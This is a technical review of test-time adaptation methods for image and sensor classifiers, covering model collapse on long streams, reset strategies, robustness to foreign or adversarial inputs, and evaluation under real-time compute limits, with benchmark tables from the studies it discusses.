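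Resetting works because ETA learns quickly. On the corruptions reserved for development, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images (200 batches), then declined more slowly than it had improved. Press and colleagues used those corruptions to choose the reset interval. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, and between 46.0% and 46.7% for every interval they tried from 500 to 2,000 batches.

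### How a model drifts into collapse

Press and colleagues reproduced a collapse in a model with two input values and two classes. They added noise almost at right angles to the direction that separates the classes, then ran Tent. The model became accurate and stayed accurate when the noise was moderate, but when the noise was strong, it was accurate only at first and then gave more and more weight to the noisy direction. Points were spread far apart in that direction, so the model could classify them very confidently but with little accuracy. The adapted weights also grew in a ResNet-50, but this became visible only well after accuracy had collapsed, so it is a poor warning sign.

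Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analysed how wrong pseudo-labels can feed on themselves. Their simplified classifier stores a centre for each of two classes, μ₀ and μ₁, and updates it with the inputs it assigns to that class. If a share ε of the inputs labelled 0 really belongs to class 1, the stored centre of class 0 moves towards

(1 − ε) μ₀ + ε μ₁.

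If the error stays at 20%, the centre moves a fifth of the way and then stops. Full collapse requires the error to grow, which can happen because a displaced centre can cause the model to misassign more samples from the other class. Eventually the model assigns every sample to class 0. Hoang and colleagues define collapse as this kind of outcome, where the model stops predicting some classes that still occur. Press and colleagues define it as accuracy falling below the source model's, which can happen earlier.

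Whether a method collapses also depends on its settings. Press and colleagues ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C for 100 million images without a collapse. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* repeated the same corruptions 20 times, for about 3 million images, and Tent averaged 20.1% accuracy, compared with 56.5% for the source model. Tent failed on the shorter stream, so length can't explain the difference, which may come from the learning rate or the optimiser. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when the noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, but their 256-batch stream is too short to rule out a slow decline.

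### Conditions that return

Hoang and colleagues repeated the "practical" stream 20 times to mimic conditions that recur, such as the similar lighting a surveillance camera records day after day. On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA did well for the first few rounds, but then its error rose above the source model's.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* also repeated CIFAR-10-C 20 times but used the standard sequence without class runs. RoTTA averaged 82.3% in this test, slightly above its 80.9% on a single pass. The two studies used separate code, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that RoTTA can tolerate repetition or class runs alone but fails when they occur together.

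Repeated streams are an imperfect model of recurring conditions because they show the same images again, whereas a real camera records new frames each night. CoTTA's rise from 36.8% to 52.8% may come partly from learning on the same images 20 times, and its 8.3% on CCC gives reason to doubt that the gain would carry over to new images. Collapse on a repeated stream is more informative, because it happened even though the model had already seen the images.

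### The case against fixed resets

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* (2026) objects that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after every reset, because the model has to relearn the current conditions, and that someone has to choose how often to reset. The paper proposes freezing the teacher instead.

The evidence covers four teacher-student methods, two batch sizes and five long streams. Besides CCC and the repeated corruption benchmarks, these include ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes, and DomainNet-126, where a model trained on photographs has to classify images in other styles. The original methods ended at least one point below the source model in 21 of 40 cases, compared with 3 of 40 with a frozen teacher. AdaContrast, which also trains the model to give similar features to altered views of one image, gained the most. Accuracy with batches of 64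 was:

| | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 | CCC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5% | 18.0% | 36.2% | 54.7% | 16.8% | 36.4% |
| Batch statistics only | 79.1% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 54.4% | 27.3% | 46.4% |
| AdaContrast | 81.8% | 18.8% | 26.5% | 61.7% | 2.4% | 38.2% |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 85.4% | 40.4% | 38.1% | 64.4% | 23.6% | 50.4% |
| RDumb | 81.1% | 41.7% | 47.5% | 59.0% | 37.0% | 53.3% |

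RDumb still has the best average of all the methods in the study at this batch size, even with the drops after resets included. Freezing the teacher prevents most collapses, but the other three methods with frozen teachers averaged 44.5% to 46.1%, slightly less than batch statistics alone, so their remaining learning did not improve the results.

The objection to the reset interval is stronger. With batches of 10, frozen AdaContrast averaged 48.8% accuracy and RDumb 46.2%, and RDumb fell below the source model on DomainNet-126. If the interval stayed at 1,000 batches, RDumb reset every 10,000 images, sooner than the 12,500 ETA had needed to reach its best accuracy in the original tests. The drops in accuracy also matter more to some users than an average suggests, since a security camera that becomes unreliable at predictable times is worse than one with the same average but steady accuracy.

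*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) uses the model's predictions to determine when to reset it and how much. The method measures how heavily each batch's predictions concentrate on a few classes and resets when this exceeds its running average. It restores the layers nearest the output first, and more layers when the excess is larger, so the model keeps some of what it has learned. On CCC Hard, the correlation between the concentration measure and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88. But a run of images of one class, such as a grazing deer, also concentrates the predictions, so it could trigger needless resets.

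### One image at a time

When a model updates on one image at a time, it has no batch to average over, so a single misleading image determines the whole update. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEGA for this case. SEGA hides 10% and then 20% of each image and measures how much the model's uncertainty changes. Large changes suggest that the predictions have become brittle. When the running average of this sensitivity exceeds seven times its lowest value so far, SEGA restores the source model. It also skips updates on the least sensitive images.

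One test ran a vision transformer through the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence, with 5,000 images each. The source model's error was 55.8%, compared with 40.8% for RDumb and 37.1% for SEGA. SAR, which filters out uncertain images and has its own recovery rule, averaged 46.1% error but reached 99.6% on the contrast corruption.

SEGA's advantage comes almost entirely from its resets. With neither the reset rule nor the skipping, its error was 62.2%, worse than the source model's. Adding only the reset rule reduced the error to 37.7%. This result supports RDumb's main lesson, that discarding what a model has learned during adaptation is often the best protection. SEGA's reset rule also improves on RDumb's fixed schedule.

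Doloriel and colleagues also mixed the corruptions image by image. On ImageNet-C, SEGA's error rose only to 39.7% and RDumb's to 41.5%, but the error of M2A, an earlier method that also hides parts of images, rose from 42.4% to 89.6%. On the smaller images of CIFAR-10-C, M2A's error barely changed, from 11.1% to 12.4%. Good results on a mixed stream of small images are therefore weak evidence that a method will handle a mixed stream of large ones. All these streams use synthetic corruptions, and Doloriel and colleagues acknowledge that their fish-farm version leaves out gradual changes in light and the growth of algae and other organisms on equipment.

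### What a test has to state

An accuracy figure for a self-updating model is interpretable only if the test states:

- **Conditions:** which corruptions occur, at what severity, in what order, and over how many images one replaces another.
- **Classes:** whether their order is random, how long the runs are, and whether a run contains different objects or frames of the same one.
- **Length:** the number of images and the number of updates, because 75,000 images mean up to 75,000 updates one at a time but fewer than 1,200 in batches of 64.
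- **Repetition:** whether conditions return, and whether the same images return with them.
- **Resets:** what triggers them, how much of the model they restore, and whether the trigger uses information that a deployed system would lack.
- **Settings:** the batch size and learning rate, and the stream on which the researchers chose them.

The test also needs results on the same stream for the source model and, if the network uses batch statistics, for batch statistics alone. It needs accuracy over time too, because an average can hide a decline.

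## Streams that contain inputs outside the task

The streams in the previous section contained only images that belonged to the task, even if they were badly degraded. A wildlife camera also photographs hikers and cars, and a self-updating model learns from those images too. In 2023, Gong and colleagues proposed a test for streams that contain such inputs, along with SoTTA, a method designed to keep them out of the updates.

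### The mixing protocol

The test shuffles benign samples together with foreign ones and lets the model adapt to everything, but counts only its accuracy on the benign samples. On CIFAR-10-C, each corruption at severity 5 supplies 10,000 benign images. Gong and colleagues add 10,000 foreign images of one of four kinds:

- near: photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes
- far: handwritten digits
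- attack: copies of the benign images, with small changes computed to cause errors on the rest of the batch
- noise: images in which every pixel value is random

The attack condition builds on *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), which showed that when a model adapts to each batch of inputs, a small share of malicious samples can change its answers on other inputs.

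This table shows accuracy on the benign images, averaged over the 15 corruptions:

| | No foreign inputs | Near | Far | Attack | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Batch statistics only | 78.4% | 76.6% | 75.2% | 55.9% | 54.8% |
| Tent | 81.0% | 74.3% | 71.2% | 68.9% | 52.1% |
| CoTTA | 82.2% | 78.4% | 74.5% | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 63.9% | 56.3% | 70.9% | 36.0% |
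| RoTTA | 75.5% | 77.7% | 77.1% | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| SoTTA | 82.2% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 80.0% |

(The paper prints 69.5% for CoTTA under attack, but the 15 results behind that average give 64.7%.)

With random noise in the stream, Tent falls from 81.0% to 52.1% and CoTTA from 82.2% to 54.8%. Both end up below the source model, which scores 57.7% regardless of what else is in the stream. Near and far images lower Tent's and CoTTA's scores by only 4 to 10 points, leaving both well above the source model.

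SoTTA and RoTTA do better under attack than with no foreign inputs. This is likely because the attack images are slightly altered copies of the benign ones, so a method that resists the alterations gets twice as much relevant data to learn from.

### How foreign inputs do harm

One way that inputs outside the task can affect a model is through normalisation. In the earlier example, a channel had mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 in a foggy batch, so a value of 2.5 became 1.0. If half the batch is instead random noise, on which the channel has mean 6 and the same standard deviation, the batch mean becomes 4 and the batch standard deviation about 2.06, so the same 2.5 becomes −0.73. The normalised differences between foggy images also shrink to about a quarter of what they were without the noise.

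The other way foreign inputs affect a model is through its parameter updates. Gong and colleagues found that a model is less confident about foreign inputs than about benign ones, especially when the foreign ones are very unlike the task's data. Its predictions for foreign inputs other than the attack images also concentrate on a few classes. Entropy minimisation makes the model more confident in those classes, and because all images share the updated parameters, its predictions for benign images shift towards the same classes. In one run with noise images, the gradients from the noise shrank quickly, which means the model was growing confident about the noise, while accuracy on the benign images dropped.

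The method in the table that only recomputes batch statistics does no learning, so comparing it with Tent gives a rough idea of how much each route matters. With random noise in the stream, that method loses 23.6 points and Tent loses 28.9, so normalisation probably explains most of the best-known result. With near images, it loses only 1.8 points and Tent loses 6.7, so the learning step causes most of Tent's loss.

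### SoTTA's memory and smoothed loss

SoTTA learns from a memory of 64 images instead of the current batch. An image enters only if the model gives its top class a probability above a threshold, which is 0.99 on CIFAR-10-C. Each new image replaces a random one from the class with the most images in memory, so the ten classes end up with about six images each. If the model assigns every noise image to one class, noise can fill about a tenth of the memory, compared with half of an ordinary batch. SoTTA also computes its normalisation statistics from the memory, using a running average, which protects them from noise images in the current batch.

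The second remedy changes the loss. Where Tent minimises the entropy E(x; θ) of the predictions, SoTTA minimises

max E(x; θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ,

the highest entropy that a small change ε in the parameters can produce. In practice, SoTTA first moves the parameters a short way in the direction that raises entropy fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. This favours regions where the loss is flat, so a large gradient from one foreign input should disturb the model less.

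Gong and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10-C:

| | No foreign inputs | Near | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 34.9% | 13.6% | 16.8% |
| Class balance only | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
| Smoothed loss only | 82.6% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Smoothed loss and threshold | 82.3% | 80.9% | 68.7% |
| Smoothed loss and class balance | 82.2% | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| All three | 82.2% | 81.4% | 80.0% |

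Adapting with only a confidence threshold works worse than not adapting at all, even on a stream with no inputs outside the task. With the smoothed loss added, class balancing helps most against noise, on which the model's predictions are heavily skewed, and the threshold helps most against images similar to the task's own.

On ImageNet-C, near images lower SoTTA's accuracy the most, from 39.8% to 27.9%, while random noise lowers it only to 39.0%. SAR, which also smooths the loss, reaches 27.6% with near images, so SoTTA's 0.3-point lead is within the variation between runs. The near images again come from CIFAR-100, and some aren't really outside the task, since both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have classes for lions and tigers.

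### A separate detector for vision-language models

*Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examines whether the classifier should adapt at all, using CLIP on 44 pairings of a task dataset with a foreign one. Each system first rejects inputs that it classifies with low confidence, and those that adapt then learn from the rest. S is the share of task inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly, and N is the share of foreign inputs that it rejects. The summary score is their harmonic mean, 2SN / (S + N), which is low if either figure is low.

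CLIP with frozen parameters beat most of the adapting methods because foreign inputs disrupted adaptation, as an experiment with the ten CIFAR-10 classes shows. Frozen CLIP scored 86.5%. Adapting it with Tent raised accuracy to 89.3% when the researchers used the true labels to remove every foreign input from the updates, but lowered it to 77.8% with the ordinary confidence filter and to 69.4% with no filter. Foreign inputs often produced gradients ten times as large as those from inputs within the task, so the few that passed the filter early had a large effect. They made the model more confident about foreign inputs in general, and the filter then let more of them through.

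The paper's own method, AdaND, leaves CLIP frozen and trains a separate detector, a single linear layer, to tell benign inputs from foreign ones. The detector is trained on CLIP's accept-or-reject decisions as pseudo-labels. AdaND sets the cut-off between the two groups at the value that splits recent scores into the two tightest clusters, so the cut-off adjusts as new scores arrive.

This rule always finds two clusters, even when every input belongs to the task. On a clean stream it would separate easy images from hard ones and reject the hard ones. AdaND therefore inserts an image of Gaussian noise after every eight inputs, so that the lower cluster always contains something from outside the task. The inserted images don't count towards the score. On a clean ImageNet stream, accuracy was 37.5% without them and 64.0% with them. On contaminated streams, the harmonic mean was 73.0% without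 them and 73.1% with them. Frozen CLIP scored 64.8% on the same measure and SoTTA scored 59.5%.

AdaND never changes the classifier, so it doesn't help CLIP recognise corrupted images. Its higher accuracy on benign inputs can come only from rejecting fewer of them by mistake. The task datasets include no ImageNet-C images, so these results don't show how well the detector would separate a badly corrupted benign image from one from outside the task.

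### Contaminated sensor readings

In *Beyond Clean Data*, Wang, Wang and Gao (2026) applied the protocol to two time-series tasks, recognising a person's activity from motion sensors and diagnosing faults in machinery. Every batch is half benign and half contaminated. Near contamination consists of recordings of running and jumping from another activity dataset, or of a type of bearing fault from another machinery dataset. Far contamination is environmental sound. The attack and noise conditions work as they do for images, and a fifth condition, "perturb", adds distorted versions of the task's own recordings.

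The score is macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and then averages over the classes. ACCUP is an earlier adaptation method for time series, and GGPot is the new loss that the paper proposes. GGPot pulls together the features of inputs that are already similar, giving more weight to confident ones, and uses a weak repulsion to stop all the features from merging. It needs no pseudo-labels. These are the results for machinery faults:

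| | Attack | Near | Far | Noise | Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 79.4 |
| RoTTA | 91.1 | 37.5 | 62.0 | 84.8 | 43.1 |
| SoTTA | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ACCUP | 84.6 | 77.3 | 82.2 | 76.5 | 80.8 |
| ACCUP with GGPot | 92.0 | 93.6 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 92.9 |

GGPot raises ACCUP's average from 80.3 to 93.0 on this task, but only from 83.9 to 84.8 on human activity.

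RoTTA's results show that a method's ranking can depend strongly on the kind of contamination. It ranks second, behind GGPot, under attack but last with near inputs. Random noise, which did the most damage to most methods on CIFAR-10-C, does RoTTA little harm here. Near inputs may be worse because a bearing fault from outside the task looks enough like the known ones to enter RoTTA's memory under a wrong label. RoTTA also does badly in the perturb condition, where the added inputs are corrupted but belong to the task.

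SoTTA's scores differ by only 0.05 points across five quite different conditions. SoTTA may be robust to the contamination, or it may not be updating the model, since a model that never updated would also give nearly constant scores. Wang and colleagues don't report the source model's score or results on an uncontaminated stream in these comparisons. Adding the source model to the table would show which explanation is right.

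### Combining repeated predictions

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, deal with adversarial contamination by running the model on several versions of each image. Their method, SAFER, makes four randomly altered copies of the image, each with some blurring or removal of fine detail. It measures how well each version's features agree with the others', drops the version that agrees least, and averages the predictions from the rest, giving more weight to versions that agree well. An existing method such as Tent then updates the model using this average.

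The test on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same classes, replaces a share of the images with adversarial versions prepared on a different model. Average accuracy was:

| Share of images attacked | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

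These figures include the attacked images, so they aren't comparable with SoTTA's, which count only benign ones. Simply saving each image as a JPEG before adaptation gives most of the improvement. At a 50% share, SAFER is less than a point better than this, although it processes five versions of every image. Koziak and Guo report that most of the protection disappears when the attacker knows about the defence. SAFER is therefore useful against attackers who don't know about it, but it doesn't make adaptation safe on a stream that an adversary can write to.

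### Whether half the stream is foreign

Whether a 50% share is realistic depends on the application. At some camera traps, something other than an animal triggers up to 70% of photographs, so half is not extreme. The share would be far lower for a hospital scanner that receives only one kind of image.

Most of the tests leave out the lower shares of contamination. Gong and colleagues varied the noise from 5,000 to 20,000 images alongside 10,000 benign ones, a range of 33% to 67%. SoTTA lost only 1.9 points between those extremes. The CLIP study used 0%, 25%, 50% and 75%. Koziak and Guo went lower with adversarial images, raising the attacked share in steps of 5%. For ordinary foreign inputs, neither Gong and colleagues nor the CLIP researchers tried a share of 1% or 5%, where the main question is whether the protection does more harm than the contamination.

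Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, also call a fixed 50% share of foreign inputs unrealistic. They ran a ResNet-50 through the ImageNet-C corruptions without resetting the model, and mixed in corrupted pictures of objects outside ImageNet's classes. The best method, OSTTA, skips inputs on which the model's confidence falls after an update. It was 40.1% accurate with 25% foreign inputs, 38.3% with 50% and 35.0% with 75%.

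Foreign inputs may also come in bursts, as when a group of hikers walks past. Li and Shelhamer placed one, two or three wholly foreign batches between benign ones and concluded that methods tolerate bursts better than mixed batches. Their figures for OSTTA don't support this, because its accuracy fell as the share of foreign inputs rose but hardly changed with their arrangement. With one foreign batch per benign batch, a 50% share, accuracy was 37.8%, against 38.3% when the inputs were mixed. With three, a 75% share, it was 35.1%, against 35.0%.

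In the same test, SoTTA reached only 3.9% accuracy when foreign inputs made up 50% of the stream, compared with 18.2% for the source model. Its accuracy was only 6.8% even without foreign inputs, so contamination is not the main cause. The long run without resets is a more likely explanation, since such runs can make a model collapse on benign images alone. A method that resists contamination can still fail because of this older problem, so a test needs to include both foreign inputs and long runs without resets.

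### Whether random pixels are a natural input

A camera almost never produces an image whose pixels are all independent of their neighbours. A covered lens gives a dark, nearly even frame, and a faulty sensor tends to give stripes, missing blocks or a colour cast. Random noise is a useful stress test, but it also produces the most quoted figures. Those figures are striking because performance drops below that of the source model, which does not happen for Tent or CoTTA on CIFAR-10-C when the stream contains near or far images instead of noise. Black frames, overexposed frames and half-transmitted files would be just as easy to generate and much closer to what goes wrong in a camera.

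Even in the near condition, the benign images are corrupted at severity 5 while the CIFAR-100 images mixed in with them are clean. This is artificial, because fog at a camera affects images of hikers and deer alike. Li and Shelhamer corrupt both groups, as do Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Domain Alignment*. This is a fairer test because methods can no longer use image quality to identify the foreign inputs.

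### Whether the system should refuse foreign inputs

SoTTA's protocol measures accuracy only on inputs that belong to the task, so it doesn't penalize a model for confidently labeling a hiker as a deer, even though that label is an error for a biologist counting deer. If half of the images in a stream fall outside the task and the system labels every image, 80% accuracy on the other half means that only 40% of all its labels are correct.

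Adaptation can improve accuracy on benign inputs while making the system worse at rejecting foreign ones. One test in the CLIP study used photographs of house numbers as the foreign inputs. Tent raised accuracy on the benign images from 83.6% to 87.2%, but the share of house numbers rejected fell from 98.4% to 52.9%. SoTTA's scoring would count this as an improvement because it covers only the benign images.

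Li and Shelhamer found the same conflict on CIFAR-10-C, again with house numbers as the foreign inputs. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random benign input gets a higher confidence score than a random foreign one, which is 50% for guessing.

| | Accuracy on benign images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 81.7% | 77.9% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% |
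| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2% |

SoTTA had the highest accuracy of all the methods in this test but was the worst at detecting foreign inputs. UniEnt lowers prediction entropy on inputs it classifies as benign and raises it on those it classifies as foreign. Its accuracy was 1.6 points lower than SoTTA's, but it separated the two groups much better.

Refusing has a price, because any filter also rejects some benign inputs. Bian and colleagues write the share of foreign inputs as κ. If a system classifies a share A of benign inputs correctly and rejects a share R of foreign ones, the share of inputs that it handles correctly is

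(1 − κ) A + κ R.

Using UniEnt's own filter to choose which inputs to refuse, Li and Shelhamer measured A = 68.5% and R = 77.0%. Without refusals, A is 84.6% and R is zero. If these rates stay the same at other shares and both kinds of error are equally harmful, refusing gives better results once foreign inputs make up more than about 17% of the stream. With SoTTA's filter, which its designers intended only for choosing what to learn from, the figure is about 27%. A busy camera trap's share of foreign inputs is well above both figures, whereas a scanner that rarely receives a foreign image would do better to answer everything, unless a wrong answer is much more harmful than a refusal.

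## Streams that do not wait for the model

Most tests of test-time adaptation release a batch of images only when the model has finished the previous one. A method that spends ten minutes on each batch scores the same as one that makes the same predictions in a millisecond. This favors slow methods, because extra computation can raise accuracy and the added time carries no penalty. A real camera keeps recording while the model updates, so a slow method either misses frames or processes them late.

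### A stream at constant speed

Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, tested 15 methods on a stream that delivers batches as fast as the source model can classify them. For each method they calculate

C = (time the method needs per batch) / (time between batches), rounded up.

The method adapts on one batch in every C. While it is adapting, a second copy of the model, with the latest parameters, classifies the batches that arrive. A slow method therefore still classifies every batch but adapts on fewer of them.

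Tent has a C of 3 and CoTTA a C of 103. The slowest method, DDA, uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to clean each picture before classification, and takes 810 times as long as plain inference. Each corruption in ImageNet-C has only 782 batches of 64 images, so DDA would still be cleaning the first batch when the stream ended.

These are average error rates for a ResNet-50 at severity 5, with a reset before each corruption:

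| | C | Stream waits | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 1 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Batch statistics only | 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| SHOT (2020) | 3 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| Tent (2020) | 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| EATA (2022) | 3 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| SAR (2023) | 8 | 56.2% | 63.4% |
| CoTTA (2022) | 103 | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| DDA (2022) | 810 | 64.4% | 82.0% |

EATA had the lowest error both when the stream waited for the model and when it ran at constant speed, but much of the ranking below it changed. At constant speed, SAR fell from second place to behind SHOT and Tent, while recomputing batch statistics, which adds almost no time, overtook CoTTA and DDA. According to the paper's text, this method also beat SAR by 1.7 points, but in the results table SAR is 3.3 points ahead.

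Adapting less often can also help. When Alfarra and colleagues ran the corruptions in sequence without resets, Tent's error was 84.6% on a waiting stream and 65.6% at constant speed, probably because it made fewer updates and so drifted less. But on the "practical" CIFAR-10-C stream, which has long runs of the same class, RoTTA's error rose from 26.5% to 49.0% when it adapted less often, above the source model's 43.5%.

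### Objections to this protocol

Sreeram and colleagues built Tempora, their 2026 framework for timed tests, partly in response to this protocol. They object that it assumes the second copy of the model uses no resources and always has a prediction available, while a small device may only have room for one model. Alfarra and colleagues had tested a single-model version in an appendix, using random guesses for the batches the model missed while it was busy. In that version, every method they tested that was slower than the stream did worse than the source model, including EATA, which had an error of 85.3%.

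Another objection is that rounding up processing times produces arbitrary penalties. If a batch arrives every 100 ms, a method that needs 101 ms and one that needs 200 ms both adapt on half the batches. In the single-model version, a method that finishes just after a batch arrives must also wait for the next one. AdaBN, which only recomputes batch statistics, needed 41.1 ms per batch on a stream with 39.9 ms between batches, so it served only 50.1% of them. Tempora keeps the newest batch in memory until the model is free, which raised AdaBN's share to 97.2%.

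Finally, the protocol ties the stream's speed to the source model's speed, so a larger model gets a slower stream. A real camera's frame rate doesn't depend on the model that processes its frames. Tempora therefore specifies its time limits in milliseconds.

### Hard deadlines

Tempora's deadline measure applies when the system permanently loses any batch it doesn't get to. Suppose N batches arrive and the system serves a subset Q of them. If a_i is its accuracy on batch i, and a lost batch contributes no correct answers, its accuracy over the whole stream is

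U = (1/N) Σ a_i, summed over the batches in Q.

Multiplying and dividing by the number of served batches, |Q|, gives

U = (|Q| / N) × (1/|Q|) Σ a_i = α × a_served,

where α is the share of batches served and a_served is the average accuracy on them. A source model that keeps up with the stream has α = 1 and scores its ordinary accuracy, a₀. Adaptation is worthwhile only if

a_served > a₀ / α.

For example, if a batch arrives every 40 ms and an adaptation method needs 80 ms per batch, the system serves half the batches, so α = 0.5. A model that is 18% accurate without adaptation must then exceed 36% with it for adaptation to help. That is feasible on ImageNet-C, where several methods exceed 40%. But if the source model were 60% accurate, the adapted model would need more than 120%, which is impossible. A more accurate source model therefore leaves less time for adaptation.

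Tempora's measure penalises skipped frames too heavily when neighbouring frames are alike. It counts each skipped frame as a failure, but if a deer grazes in view for a minute, a system that skips every other frame can reuse its last answer and lose almost no accuracy.

### Impatient users and fixed budgets

In Tempora's second situation, the system answers every batch, but late answers are worth less. A user submits a new batch as soon as the previous answer appears. If λ is the time for plain inference and w the user's wait, the answer keeps a share

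κ = 1 / (1 + (w − λ) / (T − λ))

of its value, or all of it if w is no longer than λ. T is the wait at which the value has halved. The score is the average of accuracy times κ over all batches.

Tent, for example, gives its predictions after 41 ms and then spends another 56 ms updating the model, which delays the next batch, so the user waits 97 ms. With λ = 39.9 ms and T = 50 ms, κ is only 0.15. Almost all of the delay beyond λ comes from the update. The measure applies to a user who never pauses, and one who paused for 56 ms between requests would hardly notice this delay.

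The third situation limits the total extra time for adaptation, as when a drone has to save its battery. The model adapts until it has used up a budget B, and then continues with its parameters frozen. If it adapts on a share β of the batches, the score is

U = β × a_adapt + (1 − β) × a_frozen,

where the two accuracies are averages before and after the freeze.

### What the main test found

Sreeram and colleagues compared nine methods on a ResNet-50, using the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5 and batches of 64. They used 16 time settings: five intervals between batches, from 39.9 to 159.6 ms; five values of T, from 50 to 1,000 ms; and six budgets, from 1 to 32 seconds. Plain inference on all the images of one corruption takes about 31 seconds. The 16 settings and 15 corruptions give 240 comparisons.

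Without time limits, CMF was the most accurate method on ten corruptions and DeYO on the other five. CMF needs a second pass through the network for each batch and smooths its updates to limit drift. Under time limits, it came first in 29 of the 240 comparisons and lost the rest by an average of 15 points. It was less accurate than the source model in 79. ETA, which had not led on any corruption without time limits, came first in 103 comparisons.

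The deadline scores show how this happens:

| | Time per batch | No time limit | Batch every 40 ms | Every 80 ms | Every 160 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 38.7 ms | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN | 41.1 ms | 31.7% | 30.8% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 42.9% | 16.6% | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| ETA | 97.7 ms | 48.4% | 18.7% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| CMF | 160.1 ms | 49.1% | 11.5% | 23.9% | 48.9% |
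| SAR | 195.2 ms | 44.1% | 7.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |

On the fastest stream, ETA served 41% of the batches, so it needed about 44% accuracy on them to match the source model. It reached 45.6%, which put it half a point ahead of the source model over the whole stream. AdaBN was much less accurate on the batches it served, but it served nearly all of them and scored 12 points higher than ETA overall.

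The count of 211 losses overstates the effect of time limits. CMF already lost on five of the 15 corruptions without any limit, which would give 80 losses in 240 comparisons even if timing changed nothing. A narrow loss also counts as much as a wide one. With a batch every 160 ms, CMF lost on eight corruptions but still had the highest average score of any method. The count also depends on how many strict and lenient settings the researchers chose. The scores at a particular stream speed are more useful for choosing a method.

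### How far the results depend on the test's design

The worst failures came with the smallest time budgets. With one second of extra time per corruption, five of the six methods that learn by gradient steps fell to 0.1% accuracy after the freeze, the rate for random guessing. This happened mostly because their software discards the normalisation statistics stored from training, and a few batches were too few to build reliable replacements. When Sreeram and colleagues let ETA keep the stored statistics, its accuracy rose from 0.5% to 22.7% on impulse noise and from 1.6% to 66.5% on changed brightness. On all four corruptions they report for this check, the modified ETA beat SHOT-IM, the only gradient-based method that had avoided this failure. The results show that the way a model is frozen matters, but they don't show that a short period of adaptation is harmful.

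Sreeram and colleagues assumed the curve for impatient users. They based its shape on research into how people discount delayed rewards and their values of T on research into how responsive software feels, but they did not test the curve on users of such a system. With T = 200 ms, CMF scores 28.1% and ETA scores 35.5%. If users accepted any answer within 200 ms and ignored later ones, every method in the main test would be fast enough, and CMF would score 49.1% and ETA 48.4%, the same as without time limits.

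The main test used one graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4080, and one random seed. The single seed is a minor weakness, since Alfarra and colleagues used three and found little variation in most of their results. Relying on default settings is a bigger weakness. On four corruptions, Alfarra and colleagues lowered Tent's error at constant speed from 60.8% to 55.9% just by raising its learning rate, a larger change than the time limit caused at any learning rate they tried.

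Tempora's tests also reset the model before each corruption, so they can't show whether a time limit would keep a method from collapsing on a long stream, as it partly did for Tent in the earlier study.

### Whether faster hardware removes the problem

As hardware gets faster, the problem will largely disappear for a stream of fixed speed. A card four times as fast would have the same effect as slowing the stream to a quarter of its speed, which is the last column of the table above. At that speed, the ranking of methods had an average correlation of 0.97 with the ranking without time limits, compared with −0.19 on the fastest stream. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) similarly describes its task as easy once the system can process each frame before the next one arrives.

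The RTX 4080 is fast enough for a single camera. At 30 frames per second, a batch of 64 takes 2.1 seconds to fill, and even SAR needs only 0.2 seconds to process it. The fastest stream in Tempora corresponds to about 53 such cameras sharing one card, and the slowest, which gives adaptation four times as long, corresponds to about 13. Connecting more cameras to a faster card uses up the time it saves. Pooling cameras also mixes their corruptions within a batch, which can cancel the benefit of recomputing batch statistics.

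Sreeram and colleagues ran a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10-C, using a graphics card and a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Plain inference took about 1.5 ms per batch on the card and 487 ms on the Pi. When each device received batches as fast as it could classify them, Tent scored 41.3% on the card and 24.0% on the Pi, both well below the source model's 61.3%. The card was over 300 times faster than the Pi, but it also received batches that much faster. If the batches had arrived at the Pi's rate, Tent would have kept up easily on the card and scored about 80%.

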